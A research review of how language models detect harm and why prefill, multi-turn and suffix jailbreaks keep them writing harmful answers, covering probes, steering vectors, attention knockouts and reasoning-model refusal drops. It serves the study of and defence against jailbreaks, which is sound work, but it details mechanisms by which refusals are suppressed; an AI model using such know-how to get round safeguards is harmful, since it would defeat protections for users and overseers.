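SafeProbing's repeated checks are a form of pooling, which means combining readings from several tokens into one score. If $s_t$ is a probe's score at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the common choices are

$$s_{\text{last}} = s_T, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_{\max} = \max_{t} s_t.$$

Some probes average over a short moving window and take the highest average, while others learn how much weight to give each token. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses both methods to detect unsafe responses, with a 16-token window for the first.

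Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, show how much pooling can matter. They studied seven models that write out their reasoning before answering, and trained probes to predict from the request and the reasoning whether the final answer would be harmful. This differs from detecting harm that the model has already written. The last-token probes had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.913 for average pooling and 0.925 for max pooling. (In an earlier version of the paper, a rounding error had put average pooling near chance.)

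Single-token readings were unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a probe's answer depended heavily on where someone happened to read it. But the choice of training data explains part of the gap. Averaging the published AUCs over the seven models gives:

| Training data | Last token | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers in a fixed template | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
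| Answers alone in a fixed template | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Existing conversations in chat format | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| The tested model's own reasoning | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |

When a last-token probe is trained on templated text, the last token always belongs to the same closing phrase, but in testing it belongs to the model's reasoning. The probe's AUC rose to 0.855 when it was trained on the model's own reasoning instead. Average pooling still did better, so a single token seems to give a less complete reading.

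If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the rise from 0.855 to 0.954 is about what averaging two or three independent readings would produce. Reasoning traces have far more tokens than that, so most of the remaining error must be shared across many tokens. Pooling smooths out word-to-word fluctuations, but it can't correct a probe that misclassifies the topic of the entire text.

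In Doda's tests on prompts, by contrast, max pooling flagged even the harmless XSTest prompts. For Llama, their average score rose from 0.229 at the final token to 0.998 at the highest-scoring one. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Doda trained a probe on final tokens and then applied it to every token, including kinds of states that were absent from its training data. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token also did worse under max pooling in every case.

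Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead trained their probe with the pooling included. The probe transforms each hidden state, takes the maximum of each entry across all tokens, and combines these maxima with positive and negative weights, so one alarming word doesn't automatically produce a high score. This probe is also much larger than their last-token probe, so it is fairer to compare the last-token probe with average pooling, which used the same type of classifier.

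### Why other studies find harm at response tokens

Several studies report accurate detection from the response's tokens, which seems to contradict the poor results at generated tokens. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports the opposite trend in successful jailbreaks, with hidden states drifting towards harmful regions as the response continues, even if the request looked harmless. That method follows a sequence of states, whereas Zhang and colleagues classified one token at a time. A gradual drift can be clear over many tokens even when each token is hard to classify.

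Accuracy also depends on the dataset. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on the final-layer states of Llama-3.1-8B and measured F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The probes scored 99% on WildJailbreak but only 83% on BeaverTails, where answers are labeled as harmful or not. The model was the same, so 99% can't be a general measure of how well its states represent harm. The probes had 12.6 million parameters, far more than a logistic regression, and could use more complicated patterns.

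Many tests of harmfulness probes pair harmful responses with harmful requests and benign responses with benign ones. Response tokens can attend to the request, so a probe may get much of its accuracy from information about the request. Testing the probe on refusals of harmful requests would show whether it tracks the content of the response, and testing it on harmful prefills after harmless requests would show whether it can detect harm that appears only in the response.

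Even a pooled probe that passes both tests may combine evidence of harm that the model does not. The model could in principle use attention to pool this evidence when it chooses the next word, but the probe's accuracy does not show that the model does so. The model may need little more than the grammar and topic of the last few words to continue a sentence.

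## How the forced opening controls the continuation

Kwon (July 2026) ran a series of interventions to find out what keeps a model writing the harmful answer. Most of them used Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same agreeable four-token opening. Kwon intervened on those four tokens and the next 18, which the model wrote itself.

### Adding the harm direction to the response

The simplest experiment adds the harm direction to the states at the response tokens in one layer and leaves those at the request tokens unchanged. A factor $\alpha$ scales the added vector, which at $\alpha = 1$ is about as long as a typical state in that layer.

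At layer 12 of 28 with $\alpha = 1$, the refusal rate was 48%, against 14% for random directions, and the 95% interval for the difference was 22 to 46 percentage points. At layer 8 with $\alpha = 1.5$, the rates were 33% and 16%. Kwon chose both settings after a search on some of the same requests, which may have inflated the results. In a further run, with the direction taken from 200 requests and tested on 100 others, the gap was nearly as large, at 42% against 13%.

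These comparisons are with the average random direction, and random directions vary widely. At layer 12, the best random direction brought back refusal in 60% of cases, more than the harm direction did. At layer 8, four random directions, about one in six, beat the harm direction's 33%. So the harm direction works much better than a typical direction of the same length, but it isn't exceptional enough to show that the model's own refusals depend on it.

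Kwon then varied which tokens received the direction, using 60 requests.

| Tokens that received the harm direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| The opening and the first free token | 10% |
| The first seven free tokens, without the opening | 3% |
| The opening and the first seven free tokens (first half) | 57% |
| All 22 tokens | 50% |
| The last 11 tokens (second half) | 5% |

The first half of the tokens was enough on its own, and the second half had almost no effect. A run on 100 requests gave the same pattern, with 42% for the first half, 41% for all the tokens, and only 6% for the second half even at double strength.

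Refusal seems to return only if the direction is present in both the opening and several of the tokens after it. This fits the table better than Kwon's conclusion that the direction has its effect at the opening. Kwon based that conclusion on how little changing only the free tokens did, but changing the opening and a single free token also did little.

"First half" means the first 11 tokens of a 22-token window, a small part of a full answer. By the second half, the model has already written seven compliant tokens and has at most 11 left to produce a refusal phrase. The experiment shows that the early tokens matter, but a change made later in a long answer could still have an effect that this window is too short to show.

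The strength of the change also matters. At half strength across all 22 tokens, the model refused no requests. The strength needed for refusal also depends on the opening. At the usual strength, the model refused 86% of requests after a one-word opening, but only 6 to 12% after a longer one that promised detailed instructions. The model seems to have competing tendencies to refuse and to finish what the opening began.

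### Replacing the whole state

Replacing the internal state at the start of the response brought refusal back, whether the new state was averaged over harmful or benign requests. Kwon found the same in Phi-3-mini.

Both averages come from the last prompt token, where a model is about to begin its reply. Replacing the state at the start of the response with either one removes that state's information about the opening, so the model in effect starts its answer again. The remaining layers and later tokens can still attend to the harmful request, so the new answer is the usual refusal.

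### Adding the direction everywhere

Kwon added the harm direction to every token, including those of the request, at the same layer and strength as before. The model then also refused many benign requests.

| | Added to the response only | Added to every token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 48% | 58% |
| Benign requests refused | 12% | 40% |

Kwon's explanation is that the added direction makes the benign request itself register as harmful. In support of this, the model refused 40% of benign requests when the direction was added everywhere, not far below the 48% of harmful requests it refused when the direction was added only to the response. Adding the direction only to the prompt, however, restored no refusals.

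Together these results suggest that refusal after a prefill requires both a push towards refusal at the response tokens and states at the request that signal harm. The same push at the response was four times as effective on harmful requests as on benign ones. If the prefill had disconnected the request's harm signal from the output, the push should have worked about equally well on both.

The method is useful as a defence only over a narrow range of $\alpha$, even when it leaves the request alone. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the model refused 74% of harmful requests but also 28% of benign ones, and at $\alpha = 2$ its text became incoherent.

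### Adding the model's refusing state

A different vector restored refusal more reliably. For 260 harmful requests, Kwon averaged the states over the early response tokens, once while the model was refusing normally and once after the prefill, and took the difference:

$$d = \bar h_{\text{refusing}} - \bar h_{\text{prefilled}}.$$

Kwon then added $d$ to prefilled answers to 100 other harmful requests, using layer 12 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 16 in Phi-3-mini.

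| What was added, and where | Refused by Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refused by Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| $d$, at the start of the response only | 13% | 4% |
| $d$, in the first half | 74% | 69% |
| $d$, in the whole response | 78% | 71% |
| A random vector of the same length | 0% | 2% |

General disturbance of the states can't explain this result, since random vectors did almost nothing. Kwon attributes the improvement over the harm direction to using the model's full state instead of a single direction, but the average difference $d$ is also a single vector, and adding it moves every state in the same direction. $d$ differs from the harm direction because its refusing average comes from the tokens of actual refusals, so it contains whatever the states represent about being in the middle of one. It is therefore not very surprising that adding $d$ makes the model write refusal phrases, and this doesn't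 show that the harm signal normally has that effect.

With the same opening, adding $d$ raised the refusal rate for benign requests only from 12% to 18%. Both averages in $d$ come from the same harmful requests, so subtracting one from the other should cancel most of what the states contain about the request. Yet $d$ produces refusals mainly when the request is harmful. The model must therefore be combining $d$ with something else that distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, presumably the harm signal stored for the request.

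Work on other models supports the general result. Yang and colleagues restored only the refusal components that a prefill had weakened. This greatly reduced harmful answers in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

A vector can predict refusal without being able to cause it. Kwon computed such a vector from the weak-prefill experiment by subtracting the average state for requests the model complied with from the average state for requests it refused. The vector weakly predicted whether the model would refuse (AUC 0.65), but adding it after the full-strength prefill produced refusals in at most 7% of cases.

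*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) describes experiments that moved internal states between matched runs, one in which the model answered and one in which it withheld the answer. Restoring the refusal required changes at several positions, while releasing an answer took a more local change. This fits the weak effect of changing only the start of the response. However, the average difference between answering and refusing did not reliably switch the model from one to the other there, so Kwon's 74% may not carry over to other settings.

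### Blocking attention to the opening

To test what sustains the harmful answer in an unmodified run, Kwon used an attention knockout. If a token's attention scores for earlier tokens are $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the modified weight on token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{m_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_i m_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1-\lambda & \text{if } j \text{ is in the opening} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

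With $\lambda = 1$, the token receives no information directly from the opening, and its attention spreads over the rest of the text. Kwon made this change in every layer and attention head for the first nine generation steps, for the later steps, or for all of them.

In the control condition, Kwon removed an equal amount of attention from other tokens in the prompt. Matching the amount matters because a few tokens, such as the first, receive far more attention than the opening, and blocking those would disturb the text much more. Kwon wrote down the hypothesis and how to interpret each possible outcome before running the experiment on 100 harmful requests.

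| Attention removed | Refusals | Answers with harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the opening, early tokens | 24% | 18% |
| To the opening, late tokens | 4% | 53% |
| To the opening, all free tokens | 29% | 3% |
| Half of that to the opening, early tokens | 3% | 49% |
| An equal amount to other tokens, early tokens | 1% | 50% |

Phi-3-mini gave nearly the same result, with refusals rising from 1% to 25% but staying at 1% in the control. On 24 benign requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention to the opening raised refusals only from 0% to 4%.

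When the knockout kept all the free tokens from attending to the opening, harmful instructions nearly disappeared, but the model refused only 29% of the requests. By these measures, about two thirds of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful instructions. The opening therefore mainly keeps the harmful answer going, and blocking attention to it usually does not bring back a refusal.

The knockout can't change the first free token, which comes from the state at the last forced token. Kwon therefore treats the knockout as a test of how the opening sustains the answer, not how it starts the answer. Later free tokens can also continue from earlier free ones. By the late tokens, the answer may no longer have depended on the opening, which would explain why blocking only those tokens had no effect.

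### The same knockout in a base model

Two accounts could explain why the harmful answer depends on the opening. In the active suppression account, the opening triggers something in the model that weakens the signal for harm or refusal, so little is left to oppose the answer and the model complies. In the passive continuation account, the opening makes one continuation very likely, as the start of any text does, and this outweighs the push towards refusal even though nothing has weakened the signal.

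Kwon compared the accounts by repeating the knockout on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training. Kwon gave the model the request and the opening as plain text, without the chat format, and measured harmful content instead of refusals because the base model has no trained refusal to return to. If the opening worked mainly by suppressing a refusal learned in safety training, blocking the opening should have much less effect in this model.

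| Answers with harmful instructions | No knockout | Opening blocked, early tokens | Control | Opening blocked, late tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% | 68% |

The knockout removed about 65% of the harmful content in the chat model, 61% in the small base model and 56% in the larger base model. So the answer depends on the opening about as much without safety training as with it. Autoregressive consistency, the tendency of language models to continue a text as it began, would produce this pattern without any suppression.

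Kwon considers the question largely settled in favour of passive continuation, but the base-model result alone is not enough to settle it. Almost any language model should have trouble continuing an answer if it can't attend to the words that introduced it, so the base model would probably have behaved this way even if the chat model also had a suppression mechanism. The comparison between the models is better evidence, because suppression on top of ordinary continuation should have made the chat model depend more on the opening. The difference between 65% and 61% is too small to show this with 100 requests and two different text formats, so there may be some suppression, but it is unlikely to be the main effect.

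A base model is also an imperfect stand-in for a model with no tendency to refuse. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, base Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answer to about 31% of harmful requests.

### What safety training adds

To look for a part that is specific to safety training, Kwon followed the token probabilities during the knockout. When the compliant continuation becomes less likely, other tokens must become more likely, and Kwon measured how much of the lost probability went to tokens that begin a refusal:

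$$C = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}.$$

In the chat model, refusal tokens gained 0.24 of the probability that the compliant continuation lost, compared with 0.03 in the base model. This eightfold ratio exaggerates the difference, because the compliant continuation lost only 5.6 percentage points in the chat model but 17 in the base model. Refusal tokens therefore gained about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. Kwon notes that the chat model's extra gain could come from a suppressed refusal signal recovering, or from refusal being what this model usually writes when it doesn't comply.

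Suppression could also happen outside attention, in the MLP, the part of each layer that transforms each token's state separately. Kwon first subtracted the MLP outputs of runs with the prefill from those of runs without it, then added the difference to the early free tokens. Harmful content in the base model fell from 68% to 48%, and refusals in the chat model rose from 3% to 47%. The chat model's large response may not indicate a safety mechanism in the MLPs, because the added difference comes partly from refusals. Adding the refusing state has the same weakness.

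Kwon therefore used path patching, which changes one route through the network and leaves the others as they were:

1. Block attention from the early free tokens to the opening, and record what enters the MLPs at those tokens.
2. Run the same text again with attention intact, but replace only the MLP inputs with the recorded ones.

The probability of the compliant token fell by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 in the controls. Almost none of the lost probability went to refusal tokens ($C$ was 0.007 and 0.001). So the MLPs transmit part of the opening's ordinary effect on the continuation, but there is no sign that they transmit the small part specific to safety training. The test scores a fixed text one token at a time, so it could miss a weak tendency towards refusal that builds up as the model generates text.

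### The 7B chat model

It is less certain that refusal returns in larger chat models. In Qwen2.5-7B's chat version, blocking the early tokens' attention to the opening barely changed the refusal rate, which was 20% with blocking and 24% without. But harmful content fell from 16% to zero, compared with 23% in the control.

Kwon considers this consistent with passive continuation, reasoning that only some models fall back on refusing when the harmful answer loses its support. But a rise in refusals would also have fitted that view, so the result does little to test it. The early tokens also stand out less in this model, where blocking attention to the opening only at the late tokens cut harmful content to 4%. The same change had no effect in the smaller models.

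Kwon, an independent researcher, is the sole author of all these experiments and ran most of them on models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The code and a record of the controls are public, which makes the results easier to check. About a third of the controls overturned or weakened an earlier claim. The balance between continuation and refusal could differ in much larger models with more safety training.

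### A competing concept in the request

A rival account attributes jailbreaks to a second concept in the model's states that overrides its recognition of harm. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) looked for this concept in the state at the last prompt token. They paired harmful prompts with benign ones and used a singular value decomposition to find the main direction in which the pairs differed, which they call the toxic concept. They found a jailbreak concept the same way, by pairing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones. In Mistral-7B, the words closest to the toxic concept include "caution" and "warning", and those closest to the jailbreak concept often include "sure" and "yes".

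Their defence adds the toxic direction and subtracts the jailbreak direction whenever a detector flags a prompt. Across nine attacks and five models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Subtracting only the jailbreak direction reduced the rate to 12%, as one would expect if the jailbreak concept had been suppressing refusal. Adding only the toxic direction reduced it to 13%. These tests did not include random directions as a control, and random directions accounted for 14 of the 48 points in Kwon's experiment.

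All nine attacks change the request. A prefill doesn't alter the state at the last prompt token, so it can't introduce a competing concept there, and Kwon argues that the account therefore cannot explain prefills. But forced words of agreement could still introduce much the same concept at the response tokens. The base-model experiment suggests that such a concept, if it exists, helps a base model continue a harmful answer about as much as it helps a chat model, so it would mostly be part of ordinary continuation.

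The evidence of suppression is more direct when an attack changes the request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction. When an adversarial suffix follows the instruction, they attend to the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal drops sharply. A random suffix doesn't have this effect. A prefill comes after the end of the prompt, so it can't redirect the heads at that position.

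An instruction with no harmful purpose can also prompt a response that competes with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge much less often when the prompt demands a single letter as the answer. Disabling the attention heads that favour the answer letters raised the probability of refusal tokens in Llama-3.1-8B from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The heads therefore compete with refusal, but disabling them restored little of it.

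### Competing attention heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied an attack much closer to prefilling, in which words that invite the model to continue are placed outside the user's turn. They used path patching to find the attention heads that mattered most, then disabled them one at a time. The attack succeeded more often when they disabled some of these heads, which the paper calls safety heads, and less often when they disabled others, which it calls continuation heads.

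Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 16% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. On another benchmark, a defence that strengthened refusal using both groups of heads reduced attack success from 26% to 11%. Using randomly chosen heads instead only reduced it to 24%.

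Kwon had found that disabling any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not reduce its refusals of ordinary harmful requests. The findings need not conflict, because without an attack this model refuses every such request, and refusal may be strong enough to persist when any one head is disabled. When an attack succeeds only some of the time, a small change in either direction can alter the outcome.

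The safety heads also had different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful, in a format where recognising harm required an affirmative answer. Disabling the safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89% to 51.5%, so these heads help the model recognise harm. Disabling them in Qwen2.5-7B did not affect recognition, but amplifying them made the model deny that more than half of the harmful requests were harmful, which suggests that they promote negative answers.

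These results are consistent with competition between continuing and refusing, but they don't show how continuation heads help the attack. A head could support the harmful text or weaken the refusal signal.

The best evidence for attention heads that weaken refusal comes from reasoning models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to these models. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. A small set of heads lowered the score at those tokens, and disabling about the strongest 3% of them reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

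Those models wrote the reasoning themselves, and the refusal signal dropped at fixed tokens that mark the end of that reasoning, so the same heads may not be active after a prefill. Looking for them after a prefill would test active suppression more directly than the base-model comparison does. Researchers could disable the heads that lower the refusal signal at the forced tokens and, separately, an equal number of heads that support the continuation without affecting that signal. If refusal returned much more often in the first case, the opening would be suppressing refusal as well as making its own continuation likely.

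## Forced openings compared with text the model wrote itself

A prefill puts harmful text that the model did not write in the model's own turn. The base-model knockout suggests that the opening works mainly because models continue a text the way it began. If so, an opening should affect the answer about as much whether or not the model wrote it.

### What authorship can change

Authorship can't affect the hidden states directly, because nothing in the input records who wrote a token. If a model opened with an agreement only once in a thousand runs, its states in that run would from then on be identical to those under a prefill with the same words.

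Forced text can still differ statistically from text the model wrote itself, because people often force words that the model would rarely choose. The usual measure is a token's surprise, $-\ln P(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_1 \ldots \hat y_{t-1})$. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.97 to a word that starts a refusal and 0.03 to one that starts a compliant answer. The compliant word has a surprise of 3.5, while a first word sampled from the model has an average surprise of 0.13. If the next forced word has a probability of 0.9 given the first, its surprise is only 0.1. Most of the evidence that someone else wrote a fluent prefill is therefore in its first few tokens, where safety training also has most of its effect.

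A model can use this evidence only if later tokens have access to what it was about to write. The prediction at the header builds up over many layers, and later tokens can attend to its earlier stages. They can't attend to the final-layer state, because attention at each layer draws on the output of the layer below, and no layer comes after the last.

The text's position in the conversation is separate from its authorship. The tokens that mark whose turn it is are part of the input, so they can affect the model's internal states directly.

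### The same response after different histories

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful goal over several turns. Each message looks fairly innocent and builds on the model's previous answers, which the model wrote itself. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to alter its hidden states on harmful text so that it can't continue. Automated attacks on ten harmful goals succeeded in 64.2% of cases against the original model and 54.2% against the defended one. In earlier tests by the defence's developers, single-turn attacks succeeded against the defended model 3.8% of the time on average.

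To see how the models represented the harmful answers, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, on the models' states at response tokens in 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single-turn exchanges. They then took the final, harmful response from each of five successful conversations and varied what came before it.

| Text before the final response | Share of its tokens that the probe classified as harmful |
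|---|---|
| The whole conversation | low |
| The same text as a single user message | nearly the same |
| The whole conversation, with the model's earlier responses masked | higher in some cases, little changed in others |
| A direct statement of the harmful goal | much higher |

The share also tended to fall as they included more of the conversation, usually most sharply when they added the first earlier turn. The tokens of the final response stayed the same, so the differences came from the context. A harm reading at a response token can therefore depend heavily on what the user asked, even when the response itself is harmful.

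The probe was over 99% accurate on its test data, but this overstates its reliability. Bullwinkel and colleagues split the data at random by token, so tokens from one response could be in both the training and the test set. The training data also contained no long conversations, and the probe's reading might fall only because the text before the response was longer or in a different format. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the result reflects the model's own notion of harm. Putting a harmless conversation of equal length before the same response would help to settle this.

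The second row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether it matters whose turn the text is in. Moving the model's earlier answers into the user's message barely changed the readings, and the defended model still gave a harmful answer in four of the five cases. Evidently, the assistant's label didn't change how the models treated earlier text. However, the final response stayed in the model's turn in every condition. Testing this for prefills would require moving the harmful opening itself into the user's message and comparing both the harm readings and the refusal rates.

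Masking stopped the final response from attending to the model's earlier answers. In some conversations this shifted the probe's reading of the response towards harmful, so the earlier answers had been shifting it towards benign. In others the user's messages seem to have mattered more. The experiment had no control that removed an equal amount of attention to other text, and some information from the masked answers may have reached the response through later user messages.

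These results are suggestive at best, because they come from only five conversations and two versions of one model. They also concern a different failure from the one a prefill causes. In a Crescendo conversation the harm signal seems to stay low, whereas a prefill usually follows an openly harmful request that the model has already registered as harmful.

### A harmful answer that the model began itself

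Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, return to a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku that their team at Anthropic had analysed earlier. The request hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle and asked how to make one. With no part of its answer prefilled, the model solved the puzzle, wrote the word, gave some information about making a bomb and then declined at the start of the next sentence.

The team traced this with attribution graphs, which approximate part of the network with units called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or the start of a sentence. The graph for an output token shows which features contributed to it and which earlier features activated those.

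When a user asks openly how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" activate features for dangerous requests. These activate features for harmful requests in general, which promote the first word of a refusal. When the word was hidden in a puzzle, the model worked out its letters in separate computations, and their results were combined only in the output. The model had no internal representation of the word until it had written it, so it couldn't identify the request as harmful before then.

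Writing the word wasn't enough to make the model refuse either. At that token, the two most relevant features for harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak levels under the open request. The team thought this was because the model had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. To test this, they strongly activated a bomb-making feature at that token, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features that represent the word in more general contexts raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most.

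The connection appeared once the model restated the task in its own answer. Features for making a bomb rose to about 80% of their level when the request was made openly, but the probability of starting a refusal there was only about 5%. As the sentence went on, it became even harder to refuse without breaking the grammar. At the next sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a sentence to produce "However", and the model declined.

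This is a clear example of a model's internal harm signal responding to text in its own turn, and the model continues anyway. The tendency to finish a harmful response therefore doesn't depend on someone else having written the opening.

The role of the sentence boundary is less clear. When the team switched off the features for a new sentence but held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However". When they also let attention change, it kept complying. The boundary therefore seems to help refusal by changing what the model attends to, and attribution graphs do not explain those changes.

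If sentence boundaries matter in general, a prefill that stops mid-sentence should suppress refusal more than one that stops at the end of a sentence. But a model can reach the end of a sentence without refusing. After 500-token harmful prefills, Gemma-2-9B almost never refused within the next 50 tokens, which would usually include a sentence ending.

The same pressure can keep a refusal going. In a variant of the puzzle, the user asked how to detect a bomb, and the model refused, wrongly implying that the user had asked how to create explosives. According to Chen and Lindsey, the sentence needed a harmful activity to be complete after the refusal's first words, so the model supplied one. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the model continued the sentence with "bomb detection", the user's actual topic. They present this result as preliminary, and both analyses concern a handful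 of prompts to a single model.

### Reasoning as a self-written opening

Reasoning models write a long stretch of their own text before they answer, and this text can commit them much as a prefill does. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models with 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They generated five reasoning traces for each request and five answers from each trace. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

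Fixing the reasoning trace made the scores vary much less in all four models. It would have made no difference to the variation if the model had decided before it started to reason. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, but it was already low because this model refuses most such requests.

The researchers then looked at requests for which different traces led to opposite outcomes. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually. Because the researchers had picked requests for which the trace mattered most, these results show where in the trace such decisions form but not how common they are.

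In one example, five opening sentences from the Llama model's own traces were each used as a prefill for its reasoning. Two that described the request as a question from someone else led almost always to refusal, with average scores of 0.00 and 0.07. Two that took up the question directly led mostly to compliance, with scores of 0.98 and 0.87. The fifth also took up the task but scored only 0.18, so this difference in framing doesn't fully explain the scores.

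The researchers also gave the five sentences to a Qwen model trained on the same teacher's reasoning. It had written none of them, but its scores were broadly similar: 0.13 and 0.15 for the first pair, 1.00 for both of the second, and 0.58 for the fifth. The wording evidently mattered more than which model had written it. Unrelated models would make the test stronger, since Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models had learned from their teacher to associate certain openings with refusal.

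#### The first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, looked for an even earlier change in the refusal signal. They compared three reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output with ordinary chat models from the same families. They obtained refusal directions from the chat models, then measured how far each model's states lay along them. The directions also had some effect on refusal in two of the reasoning models, since adding or subtracting them changed how often those models complied.

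The reasoning models stayed fairly close to the chat models while processing a harmful request, but their refusal reading fell sharply at the first token they wrote. If $G_t$ is the chat model's reading minus the reasoning model's at token $t$, the size of the change is

$$R = \frac{G_0 - G_{-1}}{\text{average absolute value of the four readings}},$$

where $-1$ is the last token before the response and $0$ is the first token of it. The largest possible value is 400%, because the numerator contains each of the four readings once. On 100 harmful requests, the average was 189% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 100% for a Qwen model with 14 billion and 20% for one with 7 billion.

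These models nearly always start their reasoning with a word such as "Okay", whereas a chat model's refusal typically starts with "I". First-token readings therefore compare states at different words, and Kwon's harmless openings showed how much the words alone can change such a reading.

The Llama model's reading also dropped at the first token when the request was harmless, so its drop is clearly not specific to harm. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's reading stayed fairly stable on harmless requests. On harmful requests, the Llama model's reading changed the most of the three models, far more than the Qwen model's, which changed the least.

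The first word alone also cannot decide the outcome, because the models usually began with the same kind of word even when they later refused. An analysis of which parts of the prompt led to "Okay" suggests a habit of starting the task. In the reasoning model, instruction words and formatting had more influence relative to harmful words than they did in the chat models, whether it later refused or complied.

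Changing the first token had a large effect. When Yang, Yu and colleagues forced a single safety-related word there, attack success fell from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 37% to 4% in the Llama model. Adding the refusal direction at that token instead reduced it to 15% and 7%, respectively. But they did not compare these changes with a neutral word or a random direction, so some of the benefit may have come simply from replacing the usual "Okay".

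#### The drop at the end of the reasoning

Yin and colleagues found a different drop in the refusal score of poorly aligned models, at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Until then, the score was about as high as in well-aligned models from the same families. The drop was larger in deeper layers, and well-aligned reasoning models had little or no drop.

The high score may partly reflect the harmful subject rather than a tendency to refuse, because the probe's training examples of refusal came from AdvBench's harmful prompts and its examples of ordinary answers came from general conversations. A model could therefore score high throughout its reasoning without ever being close to refusing.

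This would not explain the drop. Well-aligned models do not show the drop, and disabling a few attention heads made harmful answers rarer. Both findings are evidence that the drop is connected with failing to refuse. The tokens at which it occurs also cause no such drop on benign requests, but this is weaker evidence because benign scores are presumably low already and have little room to fall.

The model's own reasoning also seems to contribute. Cutting it short and forcing the closing tokens made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. Longer reasoning gave the model more text to continue towards an answer, much as a longer prefill does. But cutting the reasoning short also removes content, so the effect of length alone is uncertain.

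Safety training could repair these models with few examples. Yin and colleagues trained two models on the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, on which the refusal score fell most. Attack success on JailbreakBench, a set of openly harmful requests, fell from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full set. This fits the view that the models already recognised the harm and needed to learn to act on that recognition. But the result can't show that selecting by the drop in refusal score found the most useful examples, because there was no comparison with 700 chosen at random.

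### Disowning a forced word

The experiments on reasoning show that a model's own text can make it stick to an answer, but not whether a model can tell its own text from someone else's. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the latter in several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using unexpected but harmless words.

The model read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. The experimenter prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, then asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident.

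A model could reach this answer by rereading the conversation and judging that the word didn't fit, or by comparing the word with what it had been about to write. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey repeated the experiment with a vector for the forced word added to the hidden states at the tokens of the original sentence. The text remained the same, but the model's earlier states now contained the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it.

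Lindsey tested 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a forced word, with several controls. In one, Lindsey added a vector for a different word to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Another checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly. Adding the forced word's vector only after the word, at the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The change therefore had to come before the word, as one would expect if the model compares the word with earlier states.

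Lindsey suggests that some attention heads check whether an output matches the prediction stored at earlier tokens. Adding the vector worked best slightly past the middle of the network, while the other experiments on noticing planted concepts worked best about two thirds of the way through. Such a check needs a layer late enough for the prediction to have begun forming and early enough to leave layers in which later tokens can use it. But the experiment doesn't identify the heads, and planting a concept may make the word seem generally more fitting without creating anything like an intention to say it.

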